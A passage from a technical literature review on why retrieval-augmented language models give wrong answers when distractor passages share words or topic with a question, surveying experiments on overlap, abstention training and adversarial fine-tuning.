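| Add sentences with keywords related to the question | 2.47 | Higher |
| Six changes of style or detail, such as scientific references | 1.97 to 2.46 | Mostly similar or lower |

The added sentence resembles those in Jia and Liang's AddSent. It states the extract's answer more explicitly and also brings the extract's wording closer to the question's, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

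The keyword edit is more informative because it raised the win rate even though the longest shared sequence was practically the same as after adding loosely related information (2.47 words against 2.46). The increase evidently didn't depend on a longer verbatim match. The new sentences may have repeated more of the question's individual words or brought the text closer to the question's topic, but the study didn't measure these separately.

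The edit that puts the question at the start is the best evidence that wording matters. It repeats the question in full but adds no argument for either side and doesn't make the extract's answer more explicit. But the prefix also indicates that the text is about the question. Wan and colleagues didn't test a prefix that says this in different words, which would show whether the repeated words mattered. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores (2026)* isolates the words better by inserting query terms into irrelevant passages, although its models graded relevance rather than answering questions.

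ConflictingQA's questions also have yes-or-no answers, so a model can't answer them by copying a name that appears beside words matching the question. The edits changed which extract the model followed, but the experiment doesn't show how a wrong name would get from a passage into an answer.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave 100 of these questions to three newer models, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B. With ordinary retrieval prompts, about half of the claims in the models' responses were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. The study measured how well responses reflected this disagreement but didn't record which documents the models followed, so it can't show whether newer models still favour text that repeats the question.

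### When many passages disagree

Real prompts often contain more than two passages. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that processes 100 retrieved passages together. They selected questions it answered correctly. For those from Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of the 100 passages contained the correct answer. The researchers replaced this answer in some passages with a random entity of the same type.

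This procedure changes only the name, so an altered passage matches the question's wording about as well as before. When the researchers altered a random quarter of the passages that contained the answer, the model changed its answer on 8% of questions. When they altered the quarter with the highest retrieval scores, or the quarter that received the most attention from the model, it changed its answer on about 30%.

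The model sometimes followed one passage even when many others contradicted it. In one test, the researchers replaced the answer in every passage that contained it, except the passage that received the most attention. The model still gave the original answer on 41% of the Natural Questions items and the substitute on 33%. When the researchers left the top three passages intact, the figures were 69% and 12%.

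A distractor near the top of the ranking is therefore likely to do more harm than one further down. But it could rank highly because it shares either words or subject matter with the question. High attention is even harder to interpret, since it partly reflects the model's own choice. The model was also biased towards the original answers by its memory. When the researchers altered a random half of the passages, the model gave the original answer about twice as often as the substitute (52% against 25%).

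A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to surface copying. They left the answer in place but negated or replaced the verb, so that the sentence no longer supported the answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, they changed "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team "did not win" or "lost". Even when they changed every sentence containing the answer, the model still gave it for 71% of questions after negation and 85% after verb replacement.

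We would expect this from a model that finds an answer of the right type among matching words and makes little use of what the sentence asserts about it. But the model could also have learned the answer in training. It was also designed to produce an answer rather than abstain, so the original may have been the best candidate left.

### Evidence from real searches

Most of these experiments used passages that a researcher or a language model had written or edited. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the findings hold for ordinary web text. The researchers collected 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a passage about it, with most passages coming from Google and Bing. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B judged each claim with and without the passage. The researchers then scored how far the passage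 moved the model's probabilities towards the verdict the passage supported, from −1 for a complete move away from that verdict to 1 for a complete move towards it.

On the generated passages of ConflictQA, a dataset of synthetic claims, the share of the claim's words that appeared in a supporting passage had the highest correlation with this score. On the real passages, every measure of similarity correlated only weakly with the score, and whether the passage came from a fact-checking site mattered more. Hagström and colleagues contrast the two results and conclude that similarity alone can't predict how models use real evidence.

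In their test, unlike the others, the model saw only one passage at a time, and similarity might matter more when two passages compete. A reranker had also selected most of the passages for their relevance to the claim, so they probably varied less in similarity than passages in general. Both factors could make the correlation look weaker than it would be if the model saw two conflicting passages together. The study is still a good reason not to generalise from synthetic pairs, in which the differences in wording may be unusually large.

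### Changing the question instead of the passages

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave newer models an English Wikipedia article and the article on the same subject in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. GPT-5.6 Terra had added a false version of one fact to the English article. The researchers then asked about that fact in English and in the other language, without changing either article. They used only facts that were more recent than the tested model's training data and that the model got wrong without the articles.

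Models strongly favoured the article in the question's language. Across eight models, answers matched the non-English article 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. Recent models such as GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the effect too. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article for 90% of questions in that article's language but only 20% of English ones. The preference persisted when the researchers put the true fact in the English article and the false one in the non-English article, with gaps of 45 to 65 points.

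A Korean question shares far more words with a Korean article than with an English one, so switching the question's language sharply changes lexical overlap without changing the question's meaning, the articles' subject or the two candidate answers. The result fits a preference for matching text and shows that current models can depend heavily on the form of a question.

But a shared language involves more than shared words. A model may favour sources that users can read, and following the other article means translating its answer. Ki and colleagues also tested embedding similarity and surface cues as alternative explanations and found that neither was significantly associated with the preference. This counts against the idea that models follow whichever article is closer to the question. Only about 29% of the altered facts were people, places or organisations, and the rest were dates, numbers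 and other details, so the gap isn't a rate of wrong-entity answers.

A comparison within the same study helps separate the effect of a matching passage from that of a rival answer. In some trials, the English article matched the English question in language and subject but lacked the fact, so it offered no competing answer. In a test on 100 questions with four extra documents from the web, GPT-5.5 gave the non-English article's answer to 95.1% of the English questions in these trials, compared with 16.8% when the English article contained a false version of the fact. For GPT-5.5, then, an article in the question's language did little harm unless it offered a rival answer. Smaller models were less reliable. In the main experiment, the three open-weight models with eight billion parameters were 12 to 18 points less likely to find the fact when the question was in English, even though the English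 article offered no alternative.

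## Experiments that vary wording and topic separately

Most of the experiments that come close to varying wording and topic separately have the language model grade search results, solve arithmetic problems or look for one fact in a long text, rather than answer questions from retrieved passages.

### Query words in irrelevant passages

Researchers who evaluate search engines now often use language models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, a job that people used to do. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models on this task with a four-point scale:

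- **0:** the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- **1:** it seems related but doesn't answer the query.
- **2:** it has some answer, which may be unclear or surrounded by other material.
- **3:** it deals only with the query and contains the exact answer.

They first compared the models' grades with those of human assessors. On average, the passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted as relevant contained 81% of the query's words, and those it correctly rejected contained 71%. The difference was in the same direction for the other eight models.

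The researchers then inserted the query at a random point in one set of passages, each made up of 100 random English words, so the right grade was always 0. GPT-4 with the simplest instructions graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. Scattering the query's words through the passage misled GPT-4 less often than inserting the query whole. GPT-4 may have been responding to runs of matching words, but a whole query also suggests what the text is meant to be about, which could also explain the difference.

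The second set contained real passages that search systems had returned for the query but that both the assessors and the model had graded 0. For all the models, adding the query or its words generally caused larger errors in these passages than in the random text. Matching words may therefore have a larger effect when the passage is already close to the subject. However, the real passages were also coherent, unlike the random text, which could explain the difference without any effect of topic. GPT-4o was not affected much by these insertions, especially in random text.

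### The answer without the words, and the words without an answer

Inserting a query into a passage adds both its words and its meaning. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* separated the two by putting one of three sentences at the start of a passage that human assessors and the model had both graded 0. The table shows the sentences for the query "do goldfish grow" and how many of the query's words each contains.

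| Inserted sentence | Query words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." | 0/3 | Yes |
| "The terms goldfish and grow are shown together as an example of word grouping …" | 2/3 | No |
| "do goldfish grow." | 3/3 | No |

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B). When a passage began with an answer that used none of the query's main words, most of the models graded the passage 1 or 2 and rarely 3. The researchers interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words.

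That reading is a little harsh. On the scale Alaofi and colleagues used, a passage with one sentence that answers the question, followed by unrelated text, deserves a 2, so only the 1s are clearly too low. To grade the example correctly, a small model must also connect "cyprinids" with the carp family, which includes goldfish, so a low grade could reflect a gap in vocabulary.

The second sentence should have left the grade at 0. Gemma graded these passages about as highly as passages that contained a real answer, while Qwen mostly graded them 0. When the bare query was inserted, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, and Mistral and Qwen were again fairly resistant. Even small models thus differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the query's words.

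The three sentences don't quite separate wording from topic. The sentence about cyprinids gives the correct answer, so it resembles a reworded gold passage. A test of topic alone would need a sentence such as "These orange cyprinids prefer cool water", which is about goldfish but doesn't answer the query. The researchers also didn't insert a neutral sentence to measure how much adding any sentence would change the grade.

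"Do goldfish grow" contains no name for a model to copy, and the model's grade of 3 doesn't show how it would have answered the question. The result is more directly relevant to rerankers, since a language model that reorders search results might rank a passage higher for repeating the query.

### Topic and shared names in arithmetic problems

An older experiment crossed topic with one kind of shared wording. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems. They varied the sentence's topic, whether it used a name from the problem, and the size of its number. In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides and needs to know how many more tickets to buy. Their templates for this problem give four combinations of topic and name:

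| | On topic | Off topic |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared name** | Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. | The shoe size of Jeanne's neighbor is 8. |
| **New name** | Ada rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. | The shoe size of Ada is 8. |

The full dataset has 58,052 problems covering these combinations. Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2022 on 4,000 of them, but report accuracy for each factor, not for each combination. The models received one worked example in one of three styles. Chain-of-thought examples reason step by step, least-to-most examples first divide the problem into smaller questions, and program examples solve it in Python.

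| Model and prompt | No added sentence | On topic | Off topic | Shared name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain-of-thought | 95.0% | 63.1% | 80.7% | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0% | 70.8% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0% | 44.1% | 63.5% | 50.7% | 58.4% |
| text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought | 80.0% | 63.3% | 72.9% | 68.7% | 68.1% |
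| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Topic made a larger difference than a shared name in every row, though only slightly larger in the last. With chain-of-thought prompts, code-davinci-002 was 17.6 points less accurate when the sentence was on topic and 8.3 points less accurate when it shared a name. For text-davinci-003 with the same prompts, the shared name made no real difference.

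A stricter measure counts a problem as solved only if the model answers it correctly with every added sentence of a given kind. On this measure, code-davinci-002 with least-to-most prompts solved 25.8% of problems when the added sentences shared a name with the problem and 35.4% when they didn't. This difference is larger than the 1.2-point difference in average accuracy. Topic had a larger effect than the name, with 23.5% of problems solved when the sentences were on-topic and 45.0% when they were off-topic.

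These averages don't show whether the effect of a shared name depends on topic, which a crossed design is meant to test. If the four kinds of sentence were equally common, an average loss of 8 points from a shared name could mean a loss of 8 points for both on-topic and off-topic sentences, or 16 points for on-topic sentences and none for off-topic ones. The dataset is public, so researchers could calculate the results for each combination of name and topic for a current model.

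Shi and colleagues conclude that the degree of lexical overlap with the problem matters, but they varied overlap only through the name. The on-topic sentences can share other words with the problem, such as "rides" when the problem is about someone who wants to ride a Ferris wheel, so part of the effect of topic may be an effect of wording. The shared name also changes the meaning, because Jeanne's neighbor has a connection to Jeanne that Ada lacks.

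The errors differ from wrong-entity answers because the models calculate a number. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. The researchers added that the monthly rent of Lucy's mother was $10. With all three kinds of prompt, code-davinci-002 subtracted the rent too and answered $66, which appears nowhere in the problem. Treating the mother's rent as one of Lucy's payments looks more like semantic confusion than copying, although the shared name may have encouraged it.

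### A matching word with no name beside it

The simplest form of surface copying requires an entity next to the matching text. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested a distractor that had the matching text without such an entity. In this benchmark, a model must answer with a character's name by finding one sentence in a long text that shares almost no words with the question. For example, the question may ask which character has been to Dresden, when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

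For this test, the researchers added a sentence that contained the question's keyword but named no character. They measured each model's effective length, the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of its score on short texts. GPT-4o's effective length fell from about 8,000 tokens on the standard benchmark to about 1,000 with the distractor. Llama 3.3 70B did even worse.

The added sentence contained no name for the model to copy, so copying from it can't explain the drop in correct answers. The matching word may instead have made the right sentence harder to find. If so, shared wording can cause errors even when the distractor doesn't supply a wrong answer. Modarressi and colleagues did not count how often the model gave another character's name.

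Wording and topic also changed together, because a sentence that contains the word "Dresden" is usually about Dresden. Replacing "Dresden" with "the capital of Saxony" would keep the topic and remove the matching word. If the reworded sentence did much less harm, the matching word would be the likely cause.

*UNREAL* (2026) used the same benchmark to compare distractors chosen by a retriever with random ones. Every prompt included the text with the answer. Retrieved distractors lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of distractors. The retrieved distractors could have been closer to the question in wording, in topic or in both.

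### Competing passages in prompts of equal length

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested question answering with retrieved passages in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models 20 excerpts of 50 words each from SQuAD paragraphs. One excerpt contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the ones BM25 ranked highest for the question. The easier version kept four of those 19 and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked excerpts. The researchers removed any distractor that contained the correct answer.

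| Model | Gold excerpt alone | 19 high-ranked distractors | 4 high-ranked and 15 low-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

These figures are shares of exactly correct answers. The easier excerpts recovered only 6 of the 28 points lost for Phi-2 and 4.5 of the 29.5 lost for Qwen, and chance could explain Qwen's gain. The gains were clearer, at 7 and 9 points, when any response containing the correct answer counted. Some of the remaining loss may come from the four high-ranked distractors that stayed in the prompt, and some from the prompt's length. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared.

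Repantis and colleagues call the effect "semantic competition", but "lexical competition" would fit the design equally well, because BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question. High-ranked excerpts probably also came from paragraphs on subjects closer to the question's, so the experiment separates competition from length but not wording from topic.

They also compared BM25 with a dense retriever by adding up to 79 high-ranked distractors, this time in 80-word excerpts. Qwen's exact answers fell from 31% to 24% with BM25's distractors and to 23% with the dense retriever's. Passages chosen for words shared with the question therefore did about as much harm as passages chosen by vector similarity. But the two retrievers may have returned many of the same passages, and the researchers did not report how many they shared.

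As a control, Luo and colleagues drew each random document from those they had selected as related to other questions, so the related and random documents came from the same pool and had similar lengths. They attribute the difference in accuracy between the two groups mainly to topical similarity, but the control doesn't remove differences in shared vocabulary.

### When the names in the question identify the answer

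In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters one problem to solve and several others to ignore. They kept the number of distractors fixed and varied how closely they resembled the target problem. In mathematics problems, similar distractors shared the target's topic but required a different operation. In analogy problems, they used the same type of relation but followed a different rule. Accuracy fell in both tasks, especially in the analogies.

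Performance didn't fall with similar distractors in a third task, where the model had to follow a chain of statements from one entity to another. These distractors were chains with the same types of entity. Gupta and colleagues explain that the entities in the question identified the right chain. Literal matching would therefore lead the model to the correct text. A distractor that contained the names in the question might have been more harmful, but this experiment did not test that.

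Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, come nearer to the ideal comparison. They start from a simplified model in which the sentence with the answer competes for attention with *N* confusable distractors. The sentence's score has a fixed upper limit, while the distractors' scores vary at random, and one high score is enough to make the model lose the answer. This puts an upper limit on accuracy:

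accuracy ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*ᴺ

Here *a* is the accuracy the model would have without using the right sentence, and *p* is the probability that a given distractor's score stays low enough to do no harm. If *a* is 0 and *p* is 0.99, accuracy can't exceed 90% with 10 distractors or 37% with 100. The formula depends on the number of competitive distractors, not directly on the length of the text, and it doesn't specify what makes a distractor competitive.

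Their experiments kept the length of the text fixed and used four types of distractor to vary the topic, the sentence format and the similarity of the entity names. Across three models, distractors in the same format as the target sentence reduced accuracy the most. Distractors with names that closely resembled the target's did not have this effect. In the lighthouse example, a name that looks like "Port Ellery" would be less likely to cause a wrong answer than a sentence built like the one with the answer.

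This supports an effect of wording, but a sentence in the same format may also supply a rival answer. In a related test on GPT-4o, the distractors stated different values in the same phrasing as the target fact, so they combined similar wording with a rival answer. The task was also to look up facts planted in filler text, where the question and the target sentence are much more uniform than in real searches.

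### Which combinations remain untested

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary lexical overlap and topical relatedness separately in retrieval-augmented question answering and count the wrong-entity answers. *RaCoT*, a paper on a prompting method that shows the model contrasting examples, partly tests high overlap with low relatedness. It measured how often a system cited irrelevant passages that had been added. The rates were 18% and 24% for the paper's own method on two question sets, and up to 57% for other methods.

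Those rates suggest that wording can lead a system to cite an irrelevant passage. But a citation doesn't show which name the system gave as its answer, and there is no comparable rate for passages that share only the question's topic.

The next table gives the nearest experiment for each cell of the ideal comparison, in which every distractor offers a rival candidate answer.

| Overlap | Relatedness | Nearest experiment | Why it doesn't fill the cell |
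|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sentences added by Jia and Liang | Counted wrong answers, but only for small extractive models |
| Low | Low | Unrelated passages from Wu and colleagues | Counted wrong cities, but did not control overlap |
| High | Low | *RaCoT* | Counted citations, not wrong names |
| Low | High | Passages on similar facts from Park and Lee | Neither measured overlap nor counted wrong names |

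Only the first two rows have counts of wrong answers, and in each, overlap and relatedness are either both high or both low. The two cells that could separate the causes, where one is high and the other is low, don't have these counts yet.

The second set of four cells, where the distractors offer no candidate answer, is also incomplete. The keyword test by Modarressi and colleagues and the experiment that inserted sentences about word grouping belong there, but the first measured accuracy and the second measured grades.

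The sentence about word grouping could help fill the cell with high overlap and low relatedness. For the question "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", researchers could write, "The words designed, lighthouse and Port Ellery appear in a crossword by Tobias Renn." This sentence contains five of the question's seven words, as many as the sentence about Port Averly, but isn't about designing a lighthouse. Its matching words are more scattered, though, so a fair test would also need a version that keeps them next to each other. Researchers could then compare how often a model answers "Renn" after reading these sentences with how often it does after reading that Renn drew plans for Port Averly's beacon.

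## What training on matching but unhelpful passages changes

Researchers can also study the cause of an error by training a model not to make it, then testing whether the correction carries over to other cases. For example, they might train a model to abstain when the passage is about an unrelated subject. If the model learns this but still answers from related passages that lack the answer, it probably learned to reject passages that are unlike the question rather than to check whether they contain the answer.

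Such a model could follow a simple rule, which is to abstain whenever

*s*(*q*, *p*) < *t*

where *s* is some measure of likeness between the question and the passage, and *t* is a threshold. Random passages score low and gold passages score high, so almost any threshold between them works during training. The rule fails on a passage about the lighthouse at Port Averly, which scores high without answering the question about Port Ellery. It fails in the same way whether *s* reflects shared words or a shared subject.

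In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to interpret such corrections. They briefly trained models on the kind of example that had caused failures, then tested them again. If a model recovers without losing accuracy on ordinary examples, its original training data probably lacked such cases. If it doesn't recover, the weakness is more likely to be in the model. One of their tests targeted sensitivity to word overlap in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training one model on 100 of these examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on ordinary examples and its accuracy on the word-overlap test.

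### Abstention on random and related passages

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) paired questions from Natural Questions with random passages and trained T5, an older language model, to respond "unanswerable". The version with 11 billion parameters abstained on 99.3% of new random passages when its training data also included passages in which a program had replaced the correct answer with another entity, and on 27.7% when it did not.

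Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, suspected that training on random passages teaches a shortcut. They trained two smaller versions, T5-Large and T5-XL, on the original and random passages from *DisentQA*. For the test, ChatGPT wrote passages of one or two sentences that had to look factual but could be made up. It followed one of two further instructions:

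- **Question-related:** discuss the question without answering it directly or mentioning the correct answer.
- **Answer-related:** mention the correct answer without discussing or answering the question.

For "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", the question-related passage praises the character and an unnamed actor's performance. The answer-related passage describes Jack Gleeson, the correct answer, walking through Dublin and painting at home. A model given either passage should abstain.

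| Model and training data | Random | Question-related | Answer-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, original and random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| T5-XL, with SQuAD 2.0 added | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| T5-Large, original and random passages | 98.3% | 0.8% | 78.2% |
| T5-Large, with SQuAD 2.0 added | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Abstention fell from 98.0% to 1.1%, as the threshold rule predicts. However, the question-related passages share both words and topic with the question, so the comparison can't show which kind of similarity the models relied on. For example, the Joffrey passage contains three of the question's four content words (*actor*, *King* and *Joffrey*) and is about the same character, while the answer-related passage contains none of the four words.

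The 1.1% also doesn't mean that the models copied a wrong name in the other cases. The Joffrey passage names no actor, so a model that answered "Jack Gleeson" would have taken the name from memory. Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report what the models answered in this test. Memory may also explain why T5-XL failed to abstain on about a third of the answer-related passages, since it could have recognised the correct name.

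T5-XL reached 98.0% on random passages without the altered passages that the larger model had needed in *DisentQA*, and Abdumalikov and colleagues say that adding those passages made no difference to abstention. Neither study explains the discrepancy, so even the ability to reject random passages may depend on details of the training.

### Adding questions that look answerable

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 make the threshold rule useless. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid people to write more than 50,000 of them about SQuAD paragraphs. Each question had to seem relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a model could spot it by low word overlap. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the plausible wrong answer is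 the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph also mentions.

After training that included these questions, both T5 models abstained on almost all the related passages. By the criterion in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, the earlier failure came from a gap in the training data rather than a limit of T5. But none of the passages ChatGPT wrote for this test answered the question, so a model that abstained on all text in that style would also have scored 100%. Abdumalikov and colleagues also don't report accuracy on answerable questions, where the same training might cause wrongful abstentions.

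Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) measured that drawback in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They trained three extractive models on either SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer, or SQuAD 2.0. They then added a sentence like AddSent's to paragraphs that contained the answer. The table gives shares of all questions. The remainder in each row is the share that the model had already failed before they added the sentence.

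| Model | Training data | Still correct | Changed to a wrong answer | Changed to abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 60.4% | 28.7% | Not possible |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 53.2% | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 1.1 | 67.7% | 24.5% | Not possible |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | 57.1% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 65.4% | 26.7% | Not possible |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 57.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% |

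Training on SQuAD 2.0 cut the new wrong answers by more than 60%, but the models often abstained instead of answering from the right sentence. Without the option to abstain, RoBERTa scored an F1 of 75.1 after training on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 70.5 after SQuAD 1.1. The training therefore helped the model choose between the sentences, though abstentions hid the improvement.

Tran and colleagues then inserted a sentence that repeated most of the question, supplied a false answer and put "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". RoBERTa's F1 fell from 78.1 to 21.0, and 41.8% of its answers changed from correct to "unanswerable". The researchers infer that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence that overlaps most with the question and use it to determine whether the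 question has an answer.

This is some of the better evidence from the training studies that wording influences which sentence the model relies on. The gold sentence and the added one are about the same subject, so topic alone doesn't explain why the model relied on the added one. However, the added sentence is also close to the question in meaning, which could explain the result instead.

Errors on ordinary documents are just as hard to interpret. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) describes a model that was asked who sang "Angel of My Life". The document said that "My Life" is a song by Billy Joel, and the model answered "Billy Joel". The paper attributes the error to lexical overlap, but a model could also make it by confusing two songs with similar titles.

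### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Abdumalikov and colleagues ran a second experiment on models trained to answer every question. ChatGPT wrote passages that discussed the question and then moved on to the correct answer without connecting the two. In a second version, the researchers replaced the correct answer with another entity. These are T5-XL's responses:

| Name in the passage | Gave that name | Gave something else from the passage | Gave an answer not in the passage | Abstained |
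|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70.7% | 2.4% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Substitute | 60.2% | 3.2% | 35.8% | 0.8% |

T5-XL gave the correct answer about 29 times as often as anything else in the passage. The researchers suggest this may be confirmation bias, a tendency to give answers the model has already learned. But the other entities may have been of the wrong type, or the passage may have contained few of them. The substitute is a fairer comparison because it appears in the same place as the correct answer, and the model gave it only 10.5 points less often.

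For wrong-entity answers, the 60.2% matters more than the difference, because the model usually gave an incorrect name even though the passage wasn't supposed to present it as the answer. A name of the right type in a passage that discusses the question was apparently enough. The passages shared both the question's words and its topic, so the experiment doesn't show which of these led the model to accept the name.

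### Training on inserted sentences

AddSent alters questions by a few fixed rules, which makes its sentences easy to recognise after training. Wang and Bansal (2018) showed in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that a model can learn to avoid these sentences without reading them any better. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF with altered paragraphs added to make up 20% of its training data, and tested it with the inserted sentence in different places.

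In one set of training data, the distractor sentence always came last, as in AddSent, and its false answers came from AddSent's short fixed list. In the other, called AddSentDiverse, the sentence appeared at a random position, and its false answer came from all SQuAD answers of the right type. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | No added sentence | Sentence last | Sentence first | Random position | Sentence first, new false answers |
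|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained with AddSent had largely learned to ignore the last sentence. When the distractor sentence appeared at a random position, 77% of the model's errors came from it. The choice of name mattered much less than position. In a separate comparison, varying only the false answers raised F1 from 73.7 to 77.1 on sentences with new false answers.

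Liu and colleagues found the same problem when they tested AddSent-style sentences. Training BiDAF on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on ordinary questions. They suspect the model relied on the fixed position of the added sentence.

Wang and Bansal also marked synonyms and antonyms in the model's input, which raised F1 on the AddSent test by only about two points, to 78.9. About a third of the remaining errors came from the inserted sentence, mostly where AddSent had changed a name or where the sentence was malformed. The trained model therefore still made errors on name swaps like Port Averly for Port Ellery.

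In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) varied the number of inserted sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote up to five for each question, such as "Robert Frost was an influential spokesman for oranges" for a question about what Rudyard Kipling was a spokesman for. After ELECTRA-Small, an extractive model, was trained on paragraphs with one such sentence at the end, it scored an F1 of 84.2 on paragraphs with the same arrangement, 34.4 on those with two sentences at the end, and 24.1 on those with one at the beginning.

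Training with four or five distractor sentences at the end raised F1 above 70 in every test except the one with a single distractor at the beginning, where it stayed below 40. Marcus couldn't explain this exception. The model may have learned two clues, that distractors come last and that several of them resemble each other, and a single sentence at the beginning offers neither.

Neither Wang and Bansal nor Marcus tested a trained model on a paraphrased distractor. If the distractor still didn't mislead the model, the training would have taught it more than to avoid sentences that repeat the question's wording.

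### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tried a similar fix on Llama models that write their own answers. They trained the models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. In the "hard" training set, half the prompts contained one relevant passage and the four passages with the highest distracting effect. The other half contained five distractors. Two comparison sets contained the top five passages from ordinary retrieval, with and without reranking.

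The target was always the correct answer, even when no passage contained it. In those cases, this training rewarded the model for answering from memory, while the abstention experiments would have rewarded it for declining to answer. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on new questions, with reranked passages as the comparison.

| Question set | Gold passage | Untrained | Trained on reranked passages | Trained on hard distractors |
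|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Absent | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| PopQA | Absent | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| TriviaQA | Absent | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| WebQA | Absent | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| Natural Questions | Present | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | Present | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | Present | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQA | Present | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

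The large gains came on questions without a gold passage. None of the passages held the answer, so the model must have relied more on memory and less on the passages. It could do this without getting better at telling a gold passage from a distractor.

Questions with a gold passage are a better test of that ability. On these questions, training on hard distractors improved accuracy over the untrained model in all four sets, but it left Llama-3.1-8B 3.4 points behind the version trained on reranked passages on Natural Questions and 3.9 points behind on PopQA. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, training on hard distractors gave the highest accuracy with a gold passage in three of the four sets.

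A breakdown for Natural Questions suggests that the larger model's loss came from ordinary retrieved passages. When the gold passage was among the most distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% after training on hard distractors and 55.7% after training on reranked passages. Among ordinary retrieved passages, the scores were 61.1% and 66.0%. Training on hard distractors may have made the model too likely to ignore useful passages. The gains don't show which feature of the hard distractors the model learned to resist.

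### A classifier that screens the passages

*Sieve and Sage* uses a separate classifier, the Sieve, to detect distractors. The Sieve processes five passages together before a language model answers, and flags the set if it contains a distractor alongside the supporting passage. Its first version was trained on 418 sets without a distractor and 396 with an entity-swapped distractor, all for questions from Natural Questions. The training data included no negated or subject-shifted passages.

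Further training used small numbers of examples from astronomy or biomedicine, again with only entity-swapped distractors. The next table gives detection scores out of 100 on medical questions.

| Training data | Entity-swapped | Negated | Subject-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.0 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| With astronomy added | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With biomedicine added | 75.7 | 92.5 | 95.7 |

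The classifier did better on the two unfamiliar types than on the one it had trained on. The paper concludes that the classifier learned to detect inconsistencies between passages. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers checked that the subject-shifted passages did not contradict the correct answer.

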